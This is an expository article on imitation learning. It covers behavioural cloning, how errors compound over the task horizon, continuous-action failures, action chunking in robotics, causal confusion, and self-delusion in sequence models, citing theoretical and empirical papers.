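# Learning from expert demonstrations before the learner can judge its own behaviour

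## What a learner that can only imitate is missing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, picks up a skill from demonstrations, which are records of an expert using that skill. It is also called "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning". It dates back to at least 1988, when an early self-driving system called ALVINN learned to steer by mimicking human drivers, and it is now a routine stage in training language models.

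A learner trained only to imitate can become quite good at a task without learning to tell good work from bad.

### A quiz without marks

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that answers a long series of questions, one at a time. After each answer, the learner sees a correct answer from the expert, but nobody marks the learner's own.

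Suppose the question is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30". The learner answers 23, and the expert's model answer is 29. When the question comes up again, the learner answers 27, and the model answer is still 29. The first answer is right and the second is wrong (27 is three times nine), but both times the learner finds out only that its number differs from the expert's. Only an exact match would show the learner that its answer was right, and exact matches quickly become rare as answers get longer. Joshi and colleagues mention gold-medal solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Correct solutions differ in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation, so the number of correct texts is enormous. A learner could write a flawless proof and never see the same text among the expert's answers.

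A learner that can only imitate can't tell from a demonstration whether its own behaviour was wrong, because the demonstration isn't a response to anything it did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) contrasts demonstrations with corrections, in which a person looks at an imperfect attempt and supplies a better version. From a correction, the learner at least finds out that its attempt could have been better. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls the discrepancy between the learner's behaviour and the expert's "a strong learning signal". That is true for training, but a discrepancy isn't necessarily an error. If the learner answers 23 and the expert answers 29, a learner that only copies will shift towards 29 even when nothing is wrong with 23.

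### Terms and methods

The expert need not be a person. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists human operators, existing control programs, historical datasets and mixtures of several experts as possible sources of demonstrations. The quiz above assumes that the expert is always right, which is convenient for theory but often false in practice.

A demonstration records the situations the expert met and what the expert did in them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word only for records that include the actions, and calls a sequence of situations alone "observations". Even a full demonstration leaves a lot out. At a crossroads, the learner sees the expert turn right, but not whether the expert was certain or would have turned left one time in five.

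A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. In the quiz, the situation is the question and the action is the answer. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores behaviour. In the quiz, it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This function exists even though the learner doesn't see it, since 23 is prime whether or not anyone tells the learner. The value of a policy, $V(\pi)$, is its average reward over questions and answers, which in the quiz is its accuracy.

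The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in one attempt at a task. Small errors can grow over a long horizon. The horizon depends partly on what counts as a step. Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, so their horizon is one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, so completing "The color of the sky" with "is" and "blue" takes two steps.

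Behavioural cloning takes in pairs of situations and expert actions, and produces a policy. From a set of candidate policies it picks the one that gives the highest probability to what the expert actually did:

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations. Each time the model answer is 29, training pushes up the probability of 29, and since probabilities must add up to one, those of other answers have to fall, including that of 23. The method needs no scores and no contact with the world in which the learner will later act. Applied to a language model, with example answers as the demonstrations, it goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning.

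Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations but infers a reward function that would explain them, and gets a policy by maximising that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between asking how the expert solves a task and asking why the expert acts that way. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some of an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot might learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that still applies on unfamiliar streets. However, most inverse reinforcement learning methods alternate between adjusting the guessed reward and training a policy to maximise it, so they usually need the real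 environment, or a model of it, to run the policy in.

Like imitation learning, reinforcement learning produces a policy, but it needs a reward signal and the opportunity to act rather than demonstrations. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of better reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is, but not where to go or even which direction to try next, so the caller has to move around to find out. In the imitation version, someone who knows the area would point to the best spot in a number of sample places, and the caller would have to generalise from those.

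### Three kinds of missing judgement

"Cannot evaluate its own behaviour" can mean that the learner cannot tell whether an output is correct, that it cannot tell when a situation is unfamiliar, or that it does not know what its other possible actions would have led to. These gaps and their remedies differ enough that treating them as one causes confusion. The division is a way to organise the material and is not an established taxonomy.

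In the quiz example, the learner has produced an output but doesn't know whether it is correct. An answer key, a test program or a competent human reader would provide that information immediately.

A learner that can only imitate also has no built-in way to detect unfamiliar situations. The usual theory of learning from examples assumes that the cases met in use come from the same source as those met in training, and the learned policy cannot tell when this assumption fails. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a program that learns to read printed characters from images of the 95 printable ASCII characters, with no Greek or Hebrew letters in its training data. If it is shown a Greek letter, it will still return one of those 95 characters, because it has no other output. Predicting the expert's actions well does not solve this problem, so some designers add a separate estimate of confidence.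 Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead assume a measure of distance between situations, so that a learner can apply what it knows to nearby cases and ask for help with distant ones.

A learner that can only imitate also doesn't know what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, because demonstrations record only what the expert did. Sun and van der Schaar note that a learner restricted to a fixed set of demonstrations cannot explore behaviours that are missing from the set, which also limits its ability to improve on what the expert showed. Barto and Dietterich illustrate the underlying logic with a telephone directory. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" can recognise the right entry on sight, without comparing it to any other. But establishing that one option is better than another requires examining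 both. An expert's demonstration spares the learner that comparison, so the learner doesn't find out how much worse the other option was.

Plaut and colleagues give a stark example they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a learner must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which from the actions themselves. Without further information, it can't safely try either action or rule either one out. Seeing an expert take the good action completely solves the practical problem, but the learner still has no evidence about where the other action leads. If it later faces a slightly different pair of actions, it will have to guess.

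A learner can have one of these gaps without the others. A system may detect that a question is unlike anything in its training but not know whether its answer is right. A programming assistant with a good set of tests can find out that its code fails and still not know whether the task was a familiar one. In the prime-number quiz, a learner that knows whether its answer is correct has almost nothing more to learn about consequences, because each answer is followed only by the next question. In driving, each action changes the situations that follow, so a learner can know that a manoeuvre was legal and smooth without knowing whether a different one would have avoided the traffic jam.

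### Why people train by imitation all the same

Many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Barto and Dietterich observe that people recognise speech and steer cars with little effort but can't explain how they do it, so they can supply many examples but no usable rule. Writing a rule that scores the behaviour, such as a formula for good driving, is often no easier. Sun and van der Schaar make the same point about acrobatic movements in robots and helpfulness in language models. Gammelli and colleagues add that a badly written reward can be harmful, since a system that maximises it may exploit the flaw.

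Copying also avoids trial and error. A reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results nobody can foresee, sometimes over millions of steps, and for a robot that works next to people this can be expensive or dangerous. Behavioural cloning does its learning from a file. (The danger doesn't vanish, of course. It moves to the moment when the learner starts to act.)

Imitation can be a sensible place to start even when the reward is clear. In the board game Go, the reward is winning, which is easy to define, but a player who moves at random will hardly ever win and so has little to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, therefore began with records of human games, which brought it to a level where it could learn from the reward. Sun and van der Schaar report that AlphaStar used data from human players in a similar way for the video game StarCraft.

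Imitation is not always the right choice. For some tasks, judging behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Few people can play master-level chess, for example, but a learning system's attempts at it can be scored. A good simulator makes trial and error easy and safe, and Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may then be more effective. They also warn against imitating an expert who is inconsistent or not very good. For language models, Sun and van der Schaar point out that the people who supply training data are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing an ideal one, and that ideal responses are prohibitively expensive to collect at scale. So although showing is easier than judging when the task is steering a car, this is doubtful for tasks such as writing a good legal summary.

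### What "safe" can mean

The most common guarantee in the theory of imitation is that the learner does nearly as well as the expert. In symbols, with $\hat\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\pi_E$ for the expert's,

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi_E) - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowed shortfall. If the expert answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the learner must get at least 93 per cent right. This is a useful promise with two obvious limits. It is relative, so a poor expert sets a low bar. It is also an average, so it puts no restriction on which questions the learner gets wrong, or on how bad a wrong answer is beyond what the reward function registers.

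That second limit becomes serious when some errors are permanent. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for an error that nothing can repair, such as a self-driving car's crash, which no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for. Most learning theory assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. Some of it does so implicitly, by comparing the learner with the best that anyone could do from the learner's present situation. By that standard, a learner that has already entered Hell in the two-door problem counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad and it can't choose a better one.

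Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, account for irreversible mistakes by having the learner maximise the product of its payoffs instead of their sum. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding it in every round. A learner with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round has a high average payoff, but its chance of surviving a thousand rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent.

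"Safe" can also mean that the learner does not pursue aims the expert lacks. This is harder to formalise because it depends on what the learner would do in situations that no demonstration covers. Suppose the city-driving robot had concluded from the expert's routes that high speed limits are good in themselves. It would drive just like the expert on the demonstrated trips, but on a new trip it might stay on the motorway past the exit. A cloned policy can't go wrong in this way because it has no inferred reward to maximise, though copying might still produce an aim the expert lacks in some other way.

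A system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. A system that faithfully copies a reckless driver performs as well as the driver and has no aims of its own, but it will eventually crash. A car that stays in the garage avoids every crash but fails to imitate any driver.

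## Behavioural cloning and how small errors grow

A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions very well and still perform badly when it acts, because its own actions then determine which situations it meets. Theorists have found that the resulting loss grows exponentially, quadratically, linearly, or not at all with the horizon, depending on the kind of task.

### One training run and one drive

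Cloning takes $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each and chooses the policy in a candidate set $\Pi$ that gives the expert's actions the highest total log-probability. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving the expert's action a probability of one half at one step lowers the total by 0.69, while giving it one in a hundred lowers the total by 4.6.

ALVINN, an early self-driving system, steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first training data came from a computer program rather than a driver. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes how the program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through these scenes, the network was tested on new artificial ones. It chose from 45 steering directions, and about 90 per cent of the time its choice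 was within two places of the right one. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

Drawing roads was slow, and real roads did not always look like the drawings, so the next version watched a person. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a training run of about five minutes, during which someone drives at roughly four miles per hour. The computer shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, the network proposes a steering direction, and training nudges the network towards the direction in which the person is steering at that moment. (The training target was a smooth hill of values centred on the driver's direction, and not literally a log-probability, but the task is the same: predict the driver.)

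Now suppose the network drives the van after learning from those images alone. The first image shows the road from the middle of the lane, like most of the training images, and the network steers almost correctly, but a small error carries the van 30 centimetres to the left. The next image shows the road from a position where the driver never put the van, so the network has no example of what to do there. It may steer badly and take the van further from the middle of the lane, where the images resemble the training images even less. This is distribution shift, and it happens because the learner's own actions now produce the situations it meets, whereas the expert's actions produced those in the training data.

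Pomerleau anticipated this problem, because a driver who keeps to the centre of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. He also worried that a long straight stretch would fill the training set with near-identical images and make the network forget how to steer through curves. He therefore used software to shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and worked out the corrected steering direction for each shifted view. This turned each camera image into 15 training examples. The resulting network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

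Pomerleau used geometry to calculate the extra steering directions, which the driver had not supplied. If a van is 1.75 metres left of centre, a formula gives how far right it has to steer. Most tasks have no comparable formula. For example, nobody can introduce an error of known size into a half-finished legal argument and compute the correction.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

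Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this drift can cost. Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the learner's error rate per step: how often it picks a different action from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert meets. Then

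$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The derivation is short. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ alone. These rates average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $\varepsilon T$. Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, and it has lost nothing. After that error it may be somewhere the expert never goes, and $\varepsilon$ gives no information about its behaviour there. In the worst case, every remaining step costs a full point more than it would have cost the expert. The extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most the chance that the learner has already gone wrong, and

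$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{error by step } t)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\ \le\ T\cdot \varepsilon T$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound on the loss is $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ points out of a possible 100. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the loss would be $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$, a hundred times less. The loss reaches 10 only if the learner errs on the first step in one attempt out of ten, never errs on any other step, and loses all 100 points in each failed attempt. Errors spread evenly over the task give about half that loss. At the same error rate, a task twice as long has a bound of 40.

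Errors can grow about as fast as this bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence item by item. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous prediction. With the numbers above, a program that errs once in a thousand steps under training conditions makes about 4.7 mistakes in a hundred steps when it relies on its own predictions.

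How much errors add to the total cost depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on an open road, where a competent driver corrects a swerve within seconds, but may be as large as $T$ on a cliff road. They prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in the horizon when $u$ is a constant. In this second bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself brings about. This rate can't be measured from expert demonstrations alone, so their algorithm, DAgger, obtains it by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

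### When a longer task is no harder

The quadratic bound gave people a reason to distrust cloning on long tasks, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) seemed to justify that distrust in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They considered learners that have $N$ recorded demonstrations and no contact with the environment. Such a learner can fall short of the expert by an amount of order $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations. Copying the expert wherever possible already does about that well, so a cleverer use of the same demonstrations would gain little in the worst case.

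Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth with the horizon is often avoidable. The classical bound, $\varepsilon T^2$, takes the error rate as given, but in practice the error rate depends on how much the learner can extract from the available demonstrations. If one policy serves for all time steps, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that policy. Suppose that some number of 100-step demonstrations gets the error rate down to 0.001. The same number of 200-step demonstrations contains twice as many examples and might bring it down to 0.0005. Doubling the horizon then raises the bound from 10 to 20, instead of to the 40 it would reach if the error rate had stayed at 0.001.

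Their proof makes this precise by way of the log loss. Adding up the logarithms over a demonstration gives the logarithm of a product, and apart from factors that belong to the environment, that product is the probability that the learner would produce the whole demonstration. So cloning with log loss fits whole attempts, even though it scores one step at a time, and standard results on maximum likelihood limit how far the learner's attempts can differ from the expert's. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

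$$V(\pi_E)-V(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ R\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward of an attempt, $R$ is the maximum total reward of one attempt, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant and a term for the confidence level. The fraction bounds the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at any point in an attempt, and $R$ bounds how much reward it can lose by leaving. The horizon $T$ does not appear explicitly. If each step gives up to one point, then $R = T$ and the bound on the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, like a proof that is either valid or not, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

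The result requires the problem to be realizable, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidates. The linear and horizon-free rates also require a single policy shared across time steps. With a separate policy for every step, each is trained only on its own step of each demonstration, so longer demonstrations no longer help. In the formula, $\log|\Pi|$ then grows in proportion to $T$, so with $R = T$ the bound is again quadratic in $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their limit for this case. Experts who vary their behaviour at random are also harder to copy. The shortfall may then shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many.

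Foster and colleagues tested cloning with log loss on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the number of demonstrations and the length of the attempts. More demonstrations reduced the shortfall, and longer attempts did not increase it. These conditions were favourable, however, because the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. A neural network is more likely to be able to represent another network's policy than that of a person who can remember earlier events and see things the camera can't.

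### An expert the learner cannot represent

Realizability fails in ordinary situations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, mention language models too small to represent all the text on the internet, weak models that learn from stronger ones, and robots that learn from an expert who knew something they don't. This failure is called misspecification, and it makes the error depend on the horizon again, even with log loss and a shared policy.

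The paper measures the gap between learner and expert with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two produce the same attempts with the same probabilities. In one of its examples, the best candidate policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, however long the task. Cloning picks a different candidate, whose distance from the expert grows with the task length $T$, on the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$, until it reaches a ceiling.

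The log loss is part of the cause. A candidate that copies the expert perfectly in 999 attempts out of 1,000 can still get the worst possible score if it gives zero probability to something the expert did in the remaining one. This is because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A mediocre candidate that gives a little probability to everything scores better. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this extreme case as trivial. Their more worrying finding is that the growth with $T$ can persist even when every candidate assigns sensible probabilities.

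In principle, a better algorithm could use the demonstrations to get within a constant factor of the best candidate's error at any horizon, but the known method takes too much computation to run in practice. For any method that adds up a loss step by step, whatever the loss, the factor grows at least in proportion to $T$ on some problems. Even for a simple family of sequence models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can bring this factor close to a constant. For sequences built from only two tokens, extra computation can reduce it from $T$ to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$, but it still grows with $T$.

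In robotics, engineers often train an expert in a simulator that reveals the exact position and speed of every limb, and then train a second policy, which sees only camera images, to copy it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) show in *To Distill or Decide?* that the resulting loss of performance depends on how accurately the hidden state can be inferred from the images. Suppose that the learner makes the best possible inference from what it has seen and still has a 0.001 chance of guessing the state wrongly at each step. Over 100 steps, their bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. The bound grows linearly with the horizon even though the total reward is bounded. Foster and colleagues could remove the dependence on the horizon when total reward is bounded, but for a realizable expert. In simulated walking and running tasks, copying became less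 competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as Song and colleagues added noise to the motors, because noise makes the hidden state harder to infer.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Counting errors works when the actions come from a list, such as the moves in a board game or the tokens in a vocabulary. It doesn't work for continuous actions such as steering angles. A learner that chooses 3.02 degrees where the driver chose 3.00 has technically made an error, and it will do so at practically every step, so the error rate is close to 1 and the bounds above are useless. We can instead measure how far apart the two actions are, but staying close to the expert's actions protects the learner much less than matching them exactly.

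Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this in a setting that looks about as easy as possible. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the situation. The system is stable with or without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, as with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Yet for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a similarly simple policy, there are problems of this kind on which the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning if it has no further access to the environment.

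Exponential growth eventually far outpaces quadratic growth. A one-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% at every step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

In the proof, the learner has two candidate systems, each with its own expert, and too little data to tell which pair it is dealing with. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Both systems are stable without intervention, so the learner could avoid instability by doing nothing, but then it would fail to match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that does match them makes at least one system unstable, and small deviations in that system compound.

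Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system and found that ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Sending no commands, or random ones, did worse at first but ended up better than every learned policy. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and cloning worked on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The theorem shows that a stable system and a well-behaved expert do not guarantee small errors.

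Ordinary cloning is safe again if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Knowing how the system responds to commands would also help in principle. A more complicated policy can help too, such as one whose randomness varies with the situation or one that takes the past into account. But if the system is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a fingertip, changing the policy or the training method doesn't help, and for some problems errors will grow exponentially unless the data change.

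Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse an easy way to change the demonstrations, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The noise keeps knocking the expert slightly off course, so the data shows how to recover. For a robot arm, this has roughly the same effect as the shifted images had for ALVINN, but the corrections come from the expert and require no geometry. They prove that such noise prevents errors from growing exponentially even when the system is unstable on its own, provided the expert can stabilise it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds.

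### Predicting several actions at once

Robot builders had meanwhile settled on a different remedy, action chunking. The policy observes the scene once, predicts the next $k$ actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Almost all leading robot policies now do this. Chunking makes the robot slower to react. If a cup slips halfway through a chunk, the arm continues with the predicted actions until the next observation.

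Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. A policy that observes the state at every step also responds to its own deviations, and a slightly wrong response can make them bigger. During a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to deviations, so the system's stability can shrink them before the next observation.

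Two papers from August 2026 dispute how much of chunking's success in real robotics comes from reducing compounding errors in this way. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) first tested a popular explanation, that a robot that decides only once every ten steps has a tenth as many chances to go wrong. They compared chunking with a "delayed" policy, which decides at every step but uses what the camera saw several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it should do no better if chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. The success rates (in per cent) on three benchmarks of simulated robot-arm tasks were as follows.

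| Benchmark | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because it predates the latest errors and so looks more like the demonstrations. Their theory supports this. In a smooth, deterministic environment, the error of a one-step policy can grow as fast as $2^T$, while chunked and delayed policies share an upper bound of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$, so the improvement doesn't depend on chunking. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, that is a reduction from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, which is still very large.

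On Tool Hang, however, a fixed delay recovers only half of the gain from chunking. To explain the rest, Lazzati and colleagues propose that a chunked policy is more robust because it combines several predictors instead of relying on one. In training, it learns to predict the same action from the current image, from the previous one, from the one before that, and so on. When they chose a chunked policy's delay at random at each step, the success rate on Tool Hang rose to 71.8 per cent, close to that of chunking itself.

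Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that committing to a chunk of actions helps mainly because human demonstrators rely on memory. Demonstrators pause, repeat small adjustments and follow plans that the camera doesn't record. A policy that sees only the last two frames can't tell whether a pause has just begun or is nearly over, so it may keep waiting, or line up a table leg repeatedly without ever picking it up. Executing a whole chunk gets the policy past these moments.

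To test this, they replaced the human demonstrators with automated experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. Looking again after every action then worked best in all four simulated tasks. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the automated expert in a furniture-assembly task, longer chunks became useful again. Compounding errors mattered too, but mainly when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy copying the memoryless expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time. From 200 demonstrations upwards, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections, which should have reduced compounding errors, also made little difference to the best length.

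The two groups agree that human memory plays a part but disagree on how large. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much the demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, whereas Zeng and colleagues mostly worked with 200 or more, and they say compounding errors matter most when demonstrations are few. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to a small training set or to an expert that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time.

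Which explanation is right affects what a designer should do. If chunking mostly makes up for a short memory, a longer memory should work better, since it doesn't slow the robot's reactions. Zeng and colleagues got 93.2 per cent success on the furniture task from policies that remembered 12 to 20 frames and looked again after at most three actions, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy. That took 1,000 demonstrations; with 200, the long-memory policies still did worse when they looked again that often. Lazzati and colleagues also report that policies with access to the full history typically perform very poorly. For someone with 50 demonstrations and little time, chunking is probably still the better choice.

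## When the expert knows or can do more than the learner

Experts can often see, know or do things that the learner can't. For example, some robot demonstrations are hard to copy because the human giving them relies on memory. Collecting more demonstrations may not help, because each new one leaves out the same things.

### Misleading cues

Suppose a network learns to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard. Whenever the driver brakes, a dashboard light comes on. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now. The network can therefore do well in training by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it won't start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn to respond to the real reason for braking,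 such as a pedestrian.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the brake-light example to explain causal confusion, in which the learner relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Testing the network on fresh demonstrations won't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too. The light stops being a reliable cue for braking only when the learner drives. The car can then fail in a completely familiar scene, unlike a van that drifts to the edge of the road.

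De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies given this information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

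They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

More demonstrations help if they separate the cue from the action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot that learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl that always stood next to it. New demonstrations can fix this if someone moves the bowl, but more recordings of normal driving can't separate the brake light from braking, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

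De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find which subset is best to switch off. To do this, the learner needs information beyond its demonstrations. It can run different versions and compare their total scores, or ask the expert about situations in which the versions disagree. Tens of trial runs were enough on the two control tasks. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but questions to the expert did not.

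Researchers have since found many other cases. A driving policy that receives the car's speed as input may learn to keep a stopped car stopped, and a policy given recent history may repeat its last action. In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues wrote in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that each case had needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert, and that nobody had shown any of these fixes to work on another case.

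They also prove that in one case no amount of data helps. A person supervises a robot that runs on a large, fixed model, and takes over when the robot goes wrong. A small add-on network learns the correction, which is the person's action minus the model's. If the model proposes moving 10 millimetres and the person moves 12, the correction is 2. If the add-on is shown the model's proposal, it can cancel the proposal and supply the whole action itself. Guo and colleagues show that learning the correction is then mathematically the same problem as cloning the person from scratch. A small network with a few takeovers can't do that well, so the robot loses the benefit of the large model's skill.

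Their solution is to leave the proposal out of the add-on's input. With two hours of human data, the full method raised a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

### Treating a guess as evidence

Sometimes the expert acts on information that the learner never receives. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it.

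In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer that it contains the prize, and a model trained on records of the expert learns to make this inference.

Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, and this choice enters its history, where it looks just like a choice by the expert. The model then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize. Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. With $\theta$ for the prize's location and $a$ for the chosen box, the mistaken and correct inferences are

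$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The "do" marks an action that the learner chose without knowing $\theta$, so only the action's result, and not the action itself, carries information about where the prize was.

Another of their examples shows that the error can outweigh evidence from the world. A gambling machine has five arms. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the learner plays arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the learner treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so overall they double even though the arm has just lost.

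Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. The learner that counted its own choices as evidence was mostly playing a wrong arm by the end of two of its three runs, while the learner that updated only on payouts was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three.

A language model is also a sequence model, and the words it produces become part of the text it uses to predict the next ones. The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

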